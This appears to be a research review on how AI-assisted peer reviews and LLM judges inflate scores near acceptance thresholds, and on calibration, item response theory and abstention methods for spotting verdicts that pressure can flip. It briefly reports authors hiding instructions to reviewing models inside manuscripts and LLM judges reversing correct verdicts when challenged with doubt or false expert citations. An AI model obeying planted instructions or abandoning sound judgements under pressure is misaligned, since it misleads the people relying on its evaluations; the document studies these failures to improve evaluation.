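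Scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19). When the reference reviewer gave a 1, the lowest score, the gap was 0.45 points (0.13 to 0.78). ICLR allowed only scores of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a gap of 0.45 could mean that a little over a fifth of the AI-assisted reviewers gave a 3 instead of a 1.

To study acceptance decisions, Latona and colleagues paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar topic that had only human reviews. Both papers had the same number of reviews, with identical scores on all but one. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted review could be paired with one that had human scores of 5, 6 and 7. The AI-assisted review's score didn't have to match because raising the score is one way such a review could help a paper.

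The conference accepted papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often than paired papers without one. The difference was 4.9 points for pairs whose shared scores averaged between 5 (marginally below the acceptance threshold) and 6 (marginally above it). Decisions changed most near the threshold, even though scores changed most for the weakest papers.

The higher scores probably explain only part of the higher acceptance rate. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, estimated that each extra point in a paper's average score raised its log-odds of acceptance at ICLR by 3.3. With four reviews, an extra 0.14 points on one of them raises the average by 0.035 and the log-odds by about 0.12. Near the acceptance line, that would raise the acceptance rate by about 2.3 percentage points, half the increase that Latona and colleagues found. The rest could be chance,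 or area chairs may find AI-assisted reviews more persuasive.

### The peak near the line in log-odds

Latona and colleagues also report their results as odds. An AI-assisted review raised the odds of acceptance by 31.1% near the line and by 13.8% overall, so the peak seems to survive the change of scale. But the overall figure pools papers with very different chances of acceptance, and pooling makes a push look smaller in log-odds than it is. The separate results for each score range give a fairer comparison:

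| Average of the shared scores | Accepted with only human reviews | Change with an AI-assisted review (points) | Change in log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 21.4% | −1.4 | −0.09 | 0.42 |
| 2 to 3 | 15.5% | +3.0 | +0.21 | 0.19 |
| 3 to 4 | 15.7% | +4.3 | +0.29 | 0.15 |
| 4 to 5 | 26.2% | +1.1 | +0.06 | 0.12 |
| 5 to 6 | 73.6% | +4.9 | +0.27 | 0.12 |
| 6 to 7 | 97.0% | −1.5 | −0.42 | 0.93 |

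(The acceptance rates come from the published regression coefficients. The highest range, 7 to 8, had too few papers for a usable estimate.)

Papers averaging 3 to 4 shifted as much in log-odds as papers averaging 5 to 6. The precision-weighted average shift across score ranges is 0.18, or 20% higher odds, and every range is within about one standard error of that. The 31% increase in odds near the acceptance line should therefore be compared with the 20% overall increase. The difference could easily be chance, and the results fit well with the same log-odds shift in every range.

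Papers averaging 4 to 5 are a useful check on those averaging 5 to 6, because the first group's acceptance rate is as far below 50% as the second group's is above it. An equal push of 0.18 would raise both rates by about 3.5 points. If papers near the line were especially easy to push, both rates should have risen by more than that, but one rose by 4.9 points and the other by only 1.1.

The acceptance rates for the weakest papers look too high. Sharma and colleagues estimate that papers averaging 2 to 3 should almost never get in, but the table shows ICLR accepting 15.5% of them. Even a 10 from the remaining reviewer would usually leave such a paper's average below 5. Some papers may be in the wrong range, so the lower rows are weak evidence for or against a peak near the acceptance line.

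### Who uses AI, and who decides

Reviewers chose whether to use AI. Those who used it may have been busier, less expert or more generous, and might have given the same scores without it. Matching the papers doesn't remove this problem, because the reviewers may still differ.

The matched comparison is also sensitive to hidden differences between paired papers. Latona and colleagues calculated that the result near the line would lose statistical significance if such a difference shifted the chance of getting the AI-assisted review within each pair from 50–50 to 52–48. A slight tendency for AI users to review more appealing papers could cause a shift that large.

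Text detection adds uncertainty because it can't show whether a reviewer asked a model to judge the paper or only to correct the English. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers from ICLR 2026. One classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and the other 5%, mainly because they treated mixed cases differently.

Blatant cases are easier to detect. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found 58 reviews from the same conference that the reviewed papers' authors had publicly accused of being AI-generated, and a detector independently flagged 50 of them.

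The area chair can also correct a generous review or add a bias of their own. Sharma and colleagues detected AI assistance in 49% of the area chairs' written summaries at ICLR 2025. Among papers with similar scores across 2024 and 2025, those with an AI-assisted summary had 24% higher odds of acceptance than those with a human-written one. Area chairs might use AI more when they have already decided to accept, so the AI may not have caused this difference.

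When the researchers asked GPT-4o to decide on 230 papers from their reviews, it was much stricter than the real area chairs. It accepted only 44 of the 107 papers the conference had accepted, and none that the conference had rejected. The area chairs evidently weren't just copying such verdicts. GPT-4o was very generous when it reviewed papers itself, so a model's leniency depends on its role.

### Evidence from later conferences

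Sharma and colleagues also compared AI-assisted and human reviews by paper quality at ICLR 2024 and 2025, using a held-out human review to measure quality. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.4–0.5 points higher than in human ones for papers that the held-out reviewer gave a 1 or a 3, but the gap was close to zero for medium and strong papers. This supports Latona and colleagues' finding about weak papers, but not the idea that higher scores help papers near the acceptance line.

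Average scores can hide changes in what reviewers recommend, however. Four reviews of 3, 5, 8 and 8 have the same average as four 6s, but only two of them recommend acceptance. Sharma and colleagues counted how often a review's score was on the same side of the line as the final decision:

| Score from the held-out reviewer | Human reviews that matched the decision | AI-assisted reviews that matched it | Difference in log-odds |
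|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.4% | 80.7% | −0.51 |
| 3 | 80.8% | 73.5% | −0.42 |
| 5 | 75.0% | 69.5% | −0.28 |
| 6 | 76.0% | 74.9% | −0.06 |
| 8 | 78.8% | 79.2% | +0.02 |
| 10 | 79.9% | 74.6% | −0.30 |

AI-assisted reviews were least reliable compared with human reviews on the weakest papers. This is some of the better field evidence that weak work is easiest to push up, because the pattern remains when the results are converted to log-odds. But leniency reduces agreement less on strong papers, which should usually be accepted, so the table may exaggerate how quickly leniency declines as paper quality rises. A wrong recommendation also matters less for a weak paper, since the other reviewers will usually outvote it.

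At ICLR 2026, scores were also higher in AI-generated reviews than in human ones. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared about 9,000 AI-generated reviews with 9,000 human ones, all of papers about language models. The average score was 4.43 in the AI-generated reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. If the two groups of reviews covered papers of different quality, that could explain some of the gap.

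The strongest counter-evidence is a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) took 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either of two policies and moved a random 1,686 to the one that banned reviewers from using LLMs. The rest stayed under the policy that let reviewers use LLMs to understand the paper and polish their own writing, but not to evaluate the paper.

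The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. In a second comparison, reviewers randomly assigned to different policies scored the same 940 papers almost identically.

Many reviewers broke the rules, which weakens the test. In a survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a forbidden way. Still, a detector classified 59% of the reviews of papers moved to the ban as human-written, compared with 37% for papers under the permissive policy. With almost four reviews per paper, this suggests that each paper under the permissive policy received about 0.8 more AI-assisted reviews than each paper moved to the ban.

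If each extra AI-assisted review raised the acceptance rate by the 3.1 points that Latona and colleagues reported, the permissive policy should have raised it by about 2.6 points. Instead, the rate was 0.5 points lower, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The score results are easier to reconcile. A rise of 0.14 on ICLR's scale corresponds to about 0.08 on ICML's, and spreading it over the extra AI-assisted reviews predicts a gap of only 0.02, close to the 0.01 that Kim and colleagues found.

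The ICML result is good evidence that allowing limited AI help has little effect on decisions. It is weaker evidence about reviewers who let a model judge the paper, because both policies banned that.

### When the model writes the whole review

Without a human reviewer to adjust the score, the gap on weak papers is much larger. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. It scored ICLR papers 2.48 points higher than humans did when the human average was 3.5, and 0.34 points lower when the human average was 7.5. The scores are compressed, as they are for essays, and also generally lenient.

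With GPT-5-mini's scores, 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers would have cleared a cut-off of 5, but that cut-off is very low. Zhu and colleagues chose it because at least 95% of the papers accepted for poster presentation had human scores above it, so some rejected papers would probably clear it with human scores too.

The cut-off also determines how easy GPT-5-mini looks to push. When Zhu and colleagues told it to be a tough evaluator, it gave 7% of papers an 8, compared with 50% when it had example papers for each score and 66% when it had none. Most of the papers moved to a 6. With a cut-off of 8, most of the papers that passed before would fail under the tough instructions. With a cut-off of 6, 80% of papers would pass under the tough instructions and 82% with the example papers, so the instructions would seem to make little difference.

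Older models were even less discriminating. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, whatever its quality. *Gen-Review* (2025) produced LLM-written reviews of ICLR papers with neutral instructions, and only 35 of the reviews gave a 5. All the others that included a score rated the paper above the acceptance line, most often with an 8.

Not all models are lenient, though. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on 898 papers and found that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.5 to 2.4 points above human reviewers, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4 scored about half a point below them on ICLR papers. About a quarter of the sampled ICLR 2025 papers had been rejected, but with a cut-off of 8, Llama would accept 97% of the sample and GPT-5.4-mini would accept none. Authors can also hide instructions to the model in their manuscripts,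 which raised many scores from some models but few from the GPT-5 family.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested stronger models on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. A third were rejects, a third were accepted as posters and a third were accepted as talks, a distinction for the best papers. The table shows median scores:

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
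|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (average for each paper) | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude matched the human scores fairly well on rejected papers and posters, so LLM judges no longer all overrate weak papers. Both models scored talks lower than humans did, while Gemini was more generous at every level. None of the three models distinguished talks from posters.

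That comparison favours the human reviewers, because the conference used their scores to choose the talks. Because of regression to the mean, a new human reviewer would probably score the talks lower too. A held-out human review, as in Latona and colleagues' design, would show how much lower the models' scores are without this selection effect.

Judges can also be harsh on work that has already passed a demanding review. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, gave four models 200 articles published in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended rejection or major revision in 75.6% of their reviews, with rates ranging from 17.5% to 100% across models. A model that finds major problems in every article isn't reacting to quality. When Hamroun planted a serious flaw in each article, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws, so harshness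 doesn't guarantee that a model will catch serious flaws.

Much of the disagreement between LLM judges and human decisions comes from where the cut-off is set. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) measured agreement between a model's scores and the real decisions on 230 papers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a fixed cut-off of 6, agreement was only 0.05, and averaging several runs did not change it. Moving the cut-off so that the model rejected about as many papers as the conference did raised agreement to 0.29.

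King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-generated reviews better than expert human ones by every measure they could construct. But a review can identify the right weaknesses and still put the paper on the wrong side of the acceptance line.

### School-leaving exams

Exam grading faces a similar problem at the pass mark. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human markers on about 1,500 trial essays from Estonia, each marked by two people. The models' scores usually fell within the human range, which is reassuring about large errors. But when two markers disagree on whether an essay should pass, a model's score can fall within their range and still decide the result.

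In Estonia's upper-secondary exam, a third person marks any essay on which the first two markers' scores differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third marker. Of the 96 appeals that year, 60% led to a higher score, though students presumably appeal when they think they have a good case. Karjus and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Xiao and colleagues in which LLMs graded clear-cut short answers well but needed human oversight on borderline ones.

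## Whether confidence and calibration reveal the pushable cases

People use LLM judges to avoid collecting human ratings for every item, so anyone who wants to predict which verdicts a push would change must rely on other clues. These are how confident the judge seems, whether it gives the same verdict when asked again, and how its scores compare with human scores on a small sample. A signal that identified borderline items would identify many of the verdicts at risk, whether those items are especially easy to push or only flip more often under an equal push.

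### Steady judges that reverse when challenged

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compared 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Running the same prompt again changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. The researchers then argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed, or giving reasons. These challenges reversed 49% of verdicts overall and 74% when they cited experts.

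The judges stated a confidence of at least 70 out of 100 for every verdict, and the paper concludes that confidence can't identify the unreliable ones. The narrow range doesn't quite prove this, because verdicts with a confidence of 75 could still have reversed more often than those with 95. But an operator who trusted every verdict with a confidence of 70 or more would have caught none of the unreliable ones. Confidence fell in 81% of the reversals, but too late to warn of them.

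The judges' written reasons were no more useful. After a reversal, the new justification overlapped with the old one by only 23% on average. The paper treats this as a sign of rationalisation, but a judge that reversed for a good reason would also need to write a new justification. Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges often changed their verdicts without mentioning the labels that had influenced them.

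Disagreement between the two judges was a better signal, as it was among the nine judges in *Jagged Judges*. Challenges reversed 75% of verdicts on the 17 pairs where the judges had initially disagreed, and 43% on the other 83. But sending the 17 disputed pairs to a person would have caught only about a quarter of the reversals.

Of the reversals the researchers could check against human preferences, 64% made the verdict worse. The judges reversed wrong verdicts more often than right ones (54% against 45%), but most reversals still did harm because 68% of the verdicts had been right to begin with. When the challenge cited experts, the judges' agreement with people fell from 67% to 48%.

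The researchers also ran a version in which they chose at random which answer to argue for. The judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they didn't shift towards the answer being argued for. The published rates imply the judges reversed about 18% of their verdicts when the challenge opposed them and 21% when it supported them. The 18% is hard to reconcile with the 49% in the main experiment, where every challenge opposed the verdict, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The two judges are also old, closely related models.

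A judge can also change its verdict and then change it back. In a sequence of three challenges, 10% of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39% after an appeal to experts, and 19% after an argument from evidence. An operator who compared only the first and last verdicts would miss many of the changes.

### Signals that work better than stated confidence

An operator with access to a model's probabilities can measure certainty by the gap between the two verdicts' probabilities, without prompting the model to rate its own confidence. Lukassen and colleagues found that, in typed decision models, the verdicts that were least certain by this measure flipped most often.

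*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested whether the margin between the two probabilities could predict which verdicts would change when the answers swapped places. It compared the margin with a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The last two columns give the chance that each method would rank a verdict that changed as riskier than one that didn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

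| Judge | Verdicts changed by a swap, out of 100 | Probability margin | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Repeating the original order changed no verdicts, so repetition would not have revealed which ones could be pushed. The classifier did better than the margin for all three judges, but it needs a model with downloadable weights and a set of verdicts already known to change. For order effects, swapping the answers is simpler than predicting what a swap would do.

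Repetition is more informative when the model's output varies from run to run. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models for verdicts on moral scenarios many times, then changed how it presented the scenarios. The estimated chance of a flip was 35–55% where a model's verdicts had varied more, but it was still 15–25% where the model had nearly always given the same verdict.

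All these signals describe the judge before it is pushed, so they can't show how strongly it will react to a particular push. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, some pushes flipped even confident verdicts.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) explains its simplest form, the Rasch model, in which a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a version that adds the rater's severity and a threshold for each score. In that version, a push of the same size across the quality scale looks just like a change in severity.

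Choi and colleagues give each score threshold its own logistic curve. They also include sharpness, a, which is how quickly the judge's scores change with quality. It is the inverse of the noise, s, in the pass/fail curve.

A sharper judge is easier to push close to a threshold and harder to push elsewhere. Suppose a push raises the threshold by 0.25 points. For work half a point above the original threshold, the chance of reaching the score falls from 62% to 56% with a blunt judge (a = 1) and from 88% to 73% with a sharp one (a = 4). For work 1.5 points above it, the chance falls from 82% to 78% with the blunt judge but stays above 99% with the sharp one.

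Choi and colleagues tested seven judges with small changes to the prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. They treated each version of the prompt like a separate exam question, with its own sharpness and thresholds, and assumed the quality of the work stayed the same. They checked whether pieces of work with the same score varied about equally in quality under every version, and how much of the variation in estimated quality reflected real differences rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

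No judge met both standards on every task. Image judges were the most sensitive to prompt wording, but with any one prompt they reliably separated good images from bad ones by their own criteria. More detailed instructions generally made text judges less sensitive to wording. The estimated quality gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring work was usually wider for the judges than for human raters. A judge that gives the lowest and highest scores only to extreme cases would produce this gap, so the result is consistent with the score compression found elsewhere.

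The thresholds between scores could show where on the scale new wording shifts a judge's scores. If the wording raised every threshold equally, it would push scores down equally across the scale, and if it raised only the top one, strong work would be the easiest to push down. But Choi and colleagues compare judges by estimated quality instead of thresholds, because a judge that uses only three of five scores has fewer thresholds to compare. Their measure of consistency also averages over the whole scale. Their results can therefore show which judges and tasks are sensitive to wording, but not which scores move most.

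The model also estimates quality from the judge's scores, so it would count a bias present under every prompt as real quality. Choi and colleagues note that it doesn't account for biases towards answer position, length or the judge's own writing. They suggest testing for these biases by comparing the scores of equally good work with and without the relevant feature.

### Correcting scores with human ratings

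An operator can correct a judge's scores by collecting a sample of items that both the judge and people have scored, fitting a map from the judge's scores to the human ones, and applying it to new scores. If people give an average of 3.7 to the items that the judge scores 3, the map turns each 3 into 3.7. This works whatever caused the judge to compress or shift its scores.

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a straight-line correction with a curved one learned by a small neural network. Morandi simulated the judge by treating GPT-4's ratings of 1,700 chatbot answers as the truth and using a formula to turn them into scores that were noisier, compressed and about 0.7 points too low on a scale of 1 to 5.

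| Correction | Rated examples | Average error per item, in points | Correlation with GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.74 | 0.896 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.36 | 0.896 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.36 | 0.896 |
| Curve | 100 | 0.34 | 0.917 |
| Curve | 1,500 | 0.32 | 0.922 |

The straight line stopped improving after 100 examples, while the curve kept improving. But Morandi had built a bend into the simulated scores that no straight line could fit, so the curve was almost certain to do better with enough data. With 100 examples, the two had similar errors, and the straight line reproduced the overall spread of scores better. A real judge's scores may bend differently or not at all, and people's ratings are noisier than GPT-4's.

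Neither map makes borderline verdicts more secure. With 100 examples, the straight line was:

corrected score = 1.10 + 0.86 × judge's score

If the pass mark is 4, a judge's score of 3.37 just passes after correction, since 1.10 + 0.86 × 3.37 = 4.00. Correcting the scores therefore passes the same items as leaving them alone and lowering the pass mark to 3.37. Any correction that always rises with the judge's score is likewise equivalent to changing the pass mark, though the new mark will differ. The correction changes which items are borderline, but those items are as easy to push as before. A push that adds 0.3 points to the judge's score still adds 0.26 to the corrected score.

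The curved map also gives an uncertainty estimate for each item, and Morandi suggests using it to choose cases for human review. With 1,500 examples, this estimate averaged only 0.022 points, while the average error was 0.32. The estimate mostly reflects uncertainty about the map's shape, not about whether the judge scored the item correctly.

### Correcting groups of similar cases

A single calibration map treats all items with the same score alike, even if the judge overrates only some of them. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a judge's confidence separately within groups of similar cases. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in the longer answer on 1,000 pairs, but people prefer the longer answer on only 600 of them. CaLLM would lower the judge's confidence on such pairs to about 60%. It looks for groups using a numerical representation of the answers, so the operator doesn't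 have to list the biases in advance.

The paper tested CaLLM on five datasets with Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model from Meta with downloadable weights. For the median dataset, errors linked to answer position fell by 64%, those linked to length by 60%, and those linked to the model family that wrote the answers by 46%. Agreement with human preferences rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. The largest datasets, with tens of thousands of human preferences, showed the biggest gains.

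CaLLM comes closer to revealing pushable verdicts, because it can show that an apparently secure verdict is unreliable. But it learns where people disagree with the judge, not which verdicts a push would change. It also misses biases that the representation doesn't capture, and its guarantee is weaker for rare groups. If none of the answers used for calibration had false expert notes attached, CaLLM cannot learn the effect of such notes.

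### Correcting an average pass rate

Sometimes an operator needs only the overall pass rate, for instance to compare two chatbots. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists use to correct for errors in medical tests:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − false pass rate) / (1 − false fail rate − false pass rate)

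In their example, the judge passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are good, it passes 450 of the good ones and 150 of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is 60%. The corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.30) = 0.50, which matches the true share of good answers.

The formula corrects the average but doesn't change any verdicts. Of the 600 passes, 150 are still wrong, as are 50 of the 400 fails, and the formula can't be used to identify them.

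The correction also works only if the error rates stay the same. Suppose a push lowers the log-odds of a pass by 0.7 for every answer. The judge now passes about 82% of good answers and 18% of bad ones, so the observed pass rate is about 50%, which happens to be correct because the push has cancelled out the judge's leniency. But the formula still subtracts the old leniency and gives (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 33%, which is 17 points too low.

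Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes. It fails if the judge's accuracy on either kind changes, which can happen even without a push. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the false gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers.

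Using separate error rates for each model didn't help much, because the estimated difference could then be anything from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends measuring each model's error rates before relying on a shared correction.

Some failures are obvious, as in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), where 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%. The 33% in the example is more dangerous because it looks plausible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of review comments made similar points. It measured the error rates on 164 pairs and applied them to 65,704, and it lists as a limitation that it assumed the rates were constant.

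If a judge that misses most faults reports none, we can infer almost nothing about how many there are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives this warning about judges that monitor customer transactions.

### Sending doubtful cases elsewhere

Another option is to accept only the verdicts that seem reliable. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a cheap judge and sends a case to a stronger one if the first judge's confidence is too low. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system abstains and leaves the case for a person.

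They choose the confidence threshold using pairs of answers that people have already compared, usually 500 of them. They start with a very strict threshold, count how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people, and calculate a cautious upper limit on the true disagreement rate. They then lower the threshold step by step as long as that limit stays within the target. If 200 pairs clear the threshold and the judge gets 10 wrong, the error rate is 5%, but the upper limit is nearly 8%. If the target is 10%, the threshold can go lower.

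This gives a guarantee about the accepted verdicts as a group. With a target of 90% agreement, the chosen threshold has at least a 90% chance of meeting it. This doesn't mean that any particular verdict has a 90% chance of being right.

The system also needs a useful measure of confidence, or it will abstain too often. GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence was higher for a correct verdict than for a wrong one only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Jung and colleagues raised this to 72–76% by showing the model examples of several people's preferences and averaging its answers across these "simulated annotators".

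The main drawback is that the system leaves many cases undecided. It gave verdicts on only 56% of pairs of summaries at a target of 90% agreement, and on 63% of pairs of chatbot answers at a target of 85%. With five simulated annotators, it also cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still decided 61% of pairs.

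The undecided cases were harder for people too. Human annotators agreed with the majority 82% of the time on those cases and 90% on the accepted ones. Abstention therefore removes some borderline cases, but the gap is small enough that many disputed cases probably remain among the accepted ones.

Later work keeps the same idea but changes the signal or the next step:

- *SCOPE* (2026) measures uncertainty from both orders of each pair, so a verdict that depends on answer order is less likely to seem certain.
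- *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives uncertain cases a second kind of evaluation before abstaining, which leaves fewer undecided.
- *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee to choices among several answers by first making a shortlist.

A judge's confidence needs to be calibrated before it can be relied on. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested a rule that accepted GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85%. On two of four datasets, the accepted verdicts agreed with people less than 85% of the time in every run.

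The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though it gave slightly fewer verdicts. A push is a more serious violation because it can change the verdict and the confidence together. If a false expert note turns an uncertain fail into a confident pass, the case clears the threshold and never reaches the stronger judge.

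An operator can partly fix this by including known pushes in the calibration cases, so that the threshold reflects the error rate under them. This will probably leave more cases undecided, and it can't cover a push that nobody has thought of. Challenges made after the verdict need a different solution, because abstention happens too early to stop them. The simplest is to let nobody argue with the judge, and to send appeals to a person or to a new judge that hasn't seen the argument.
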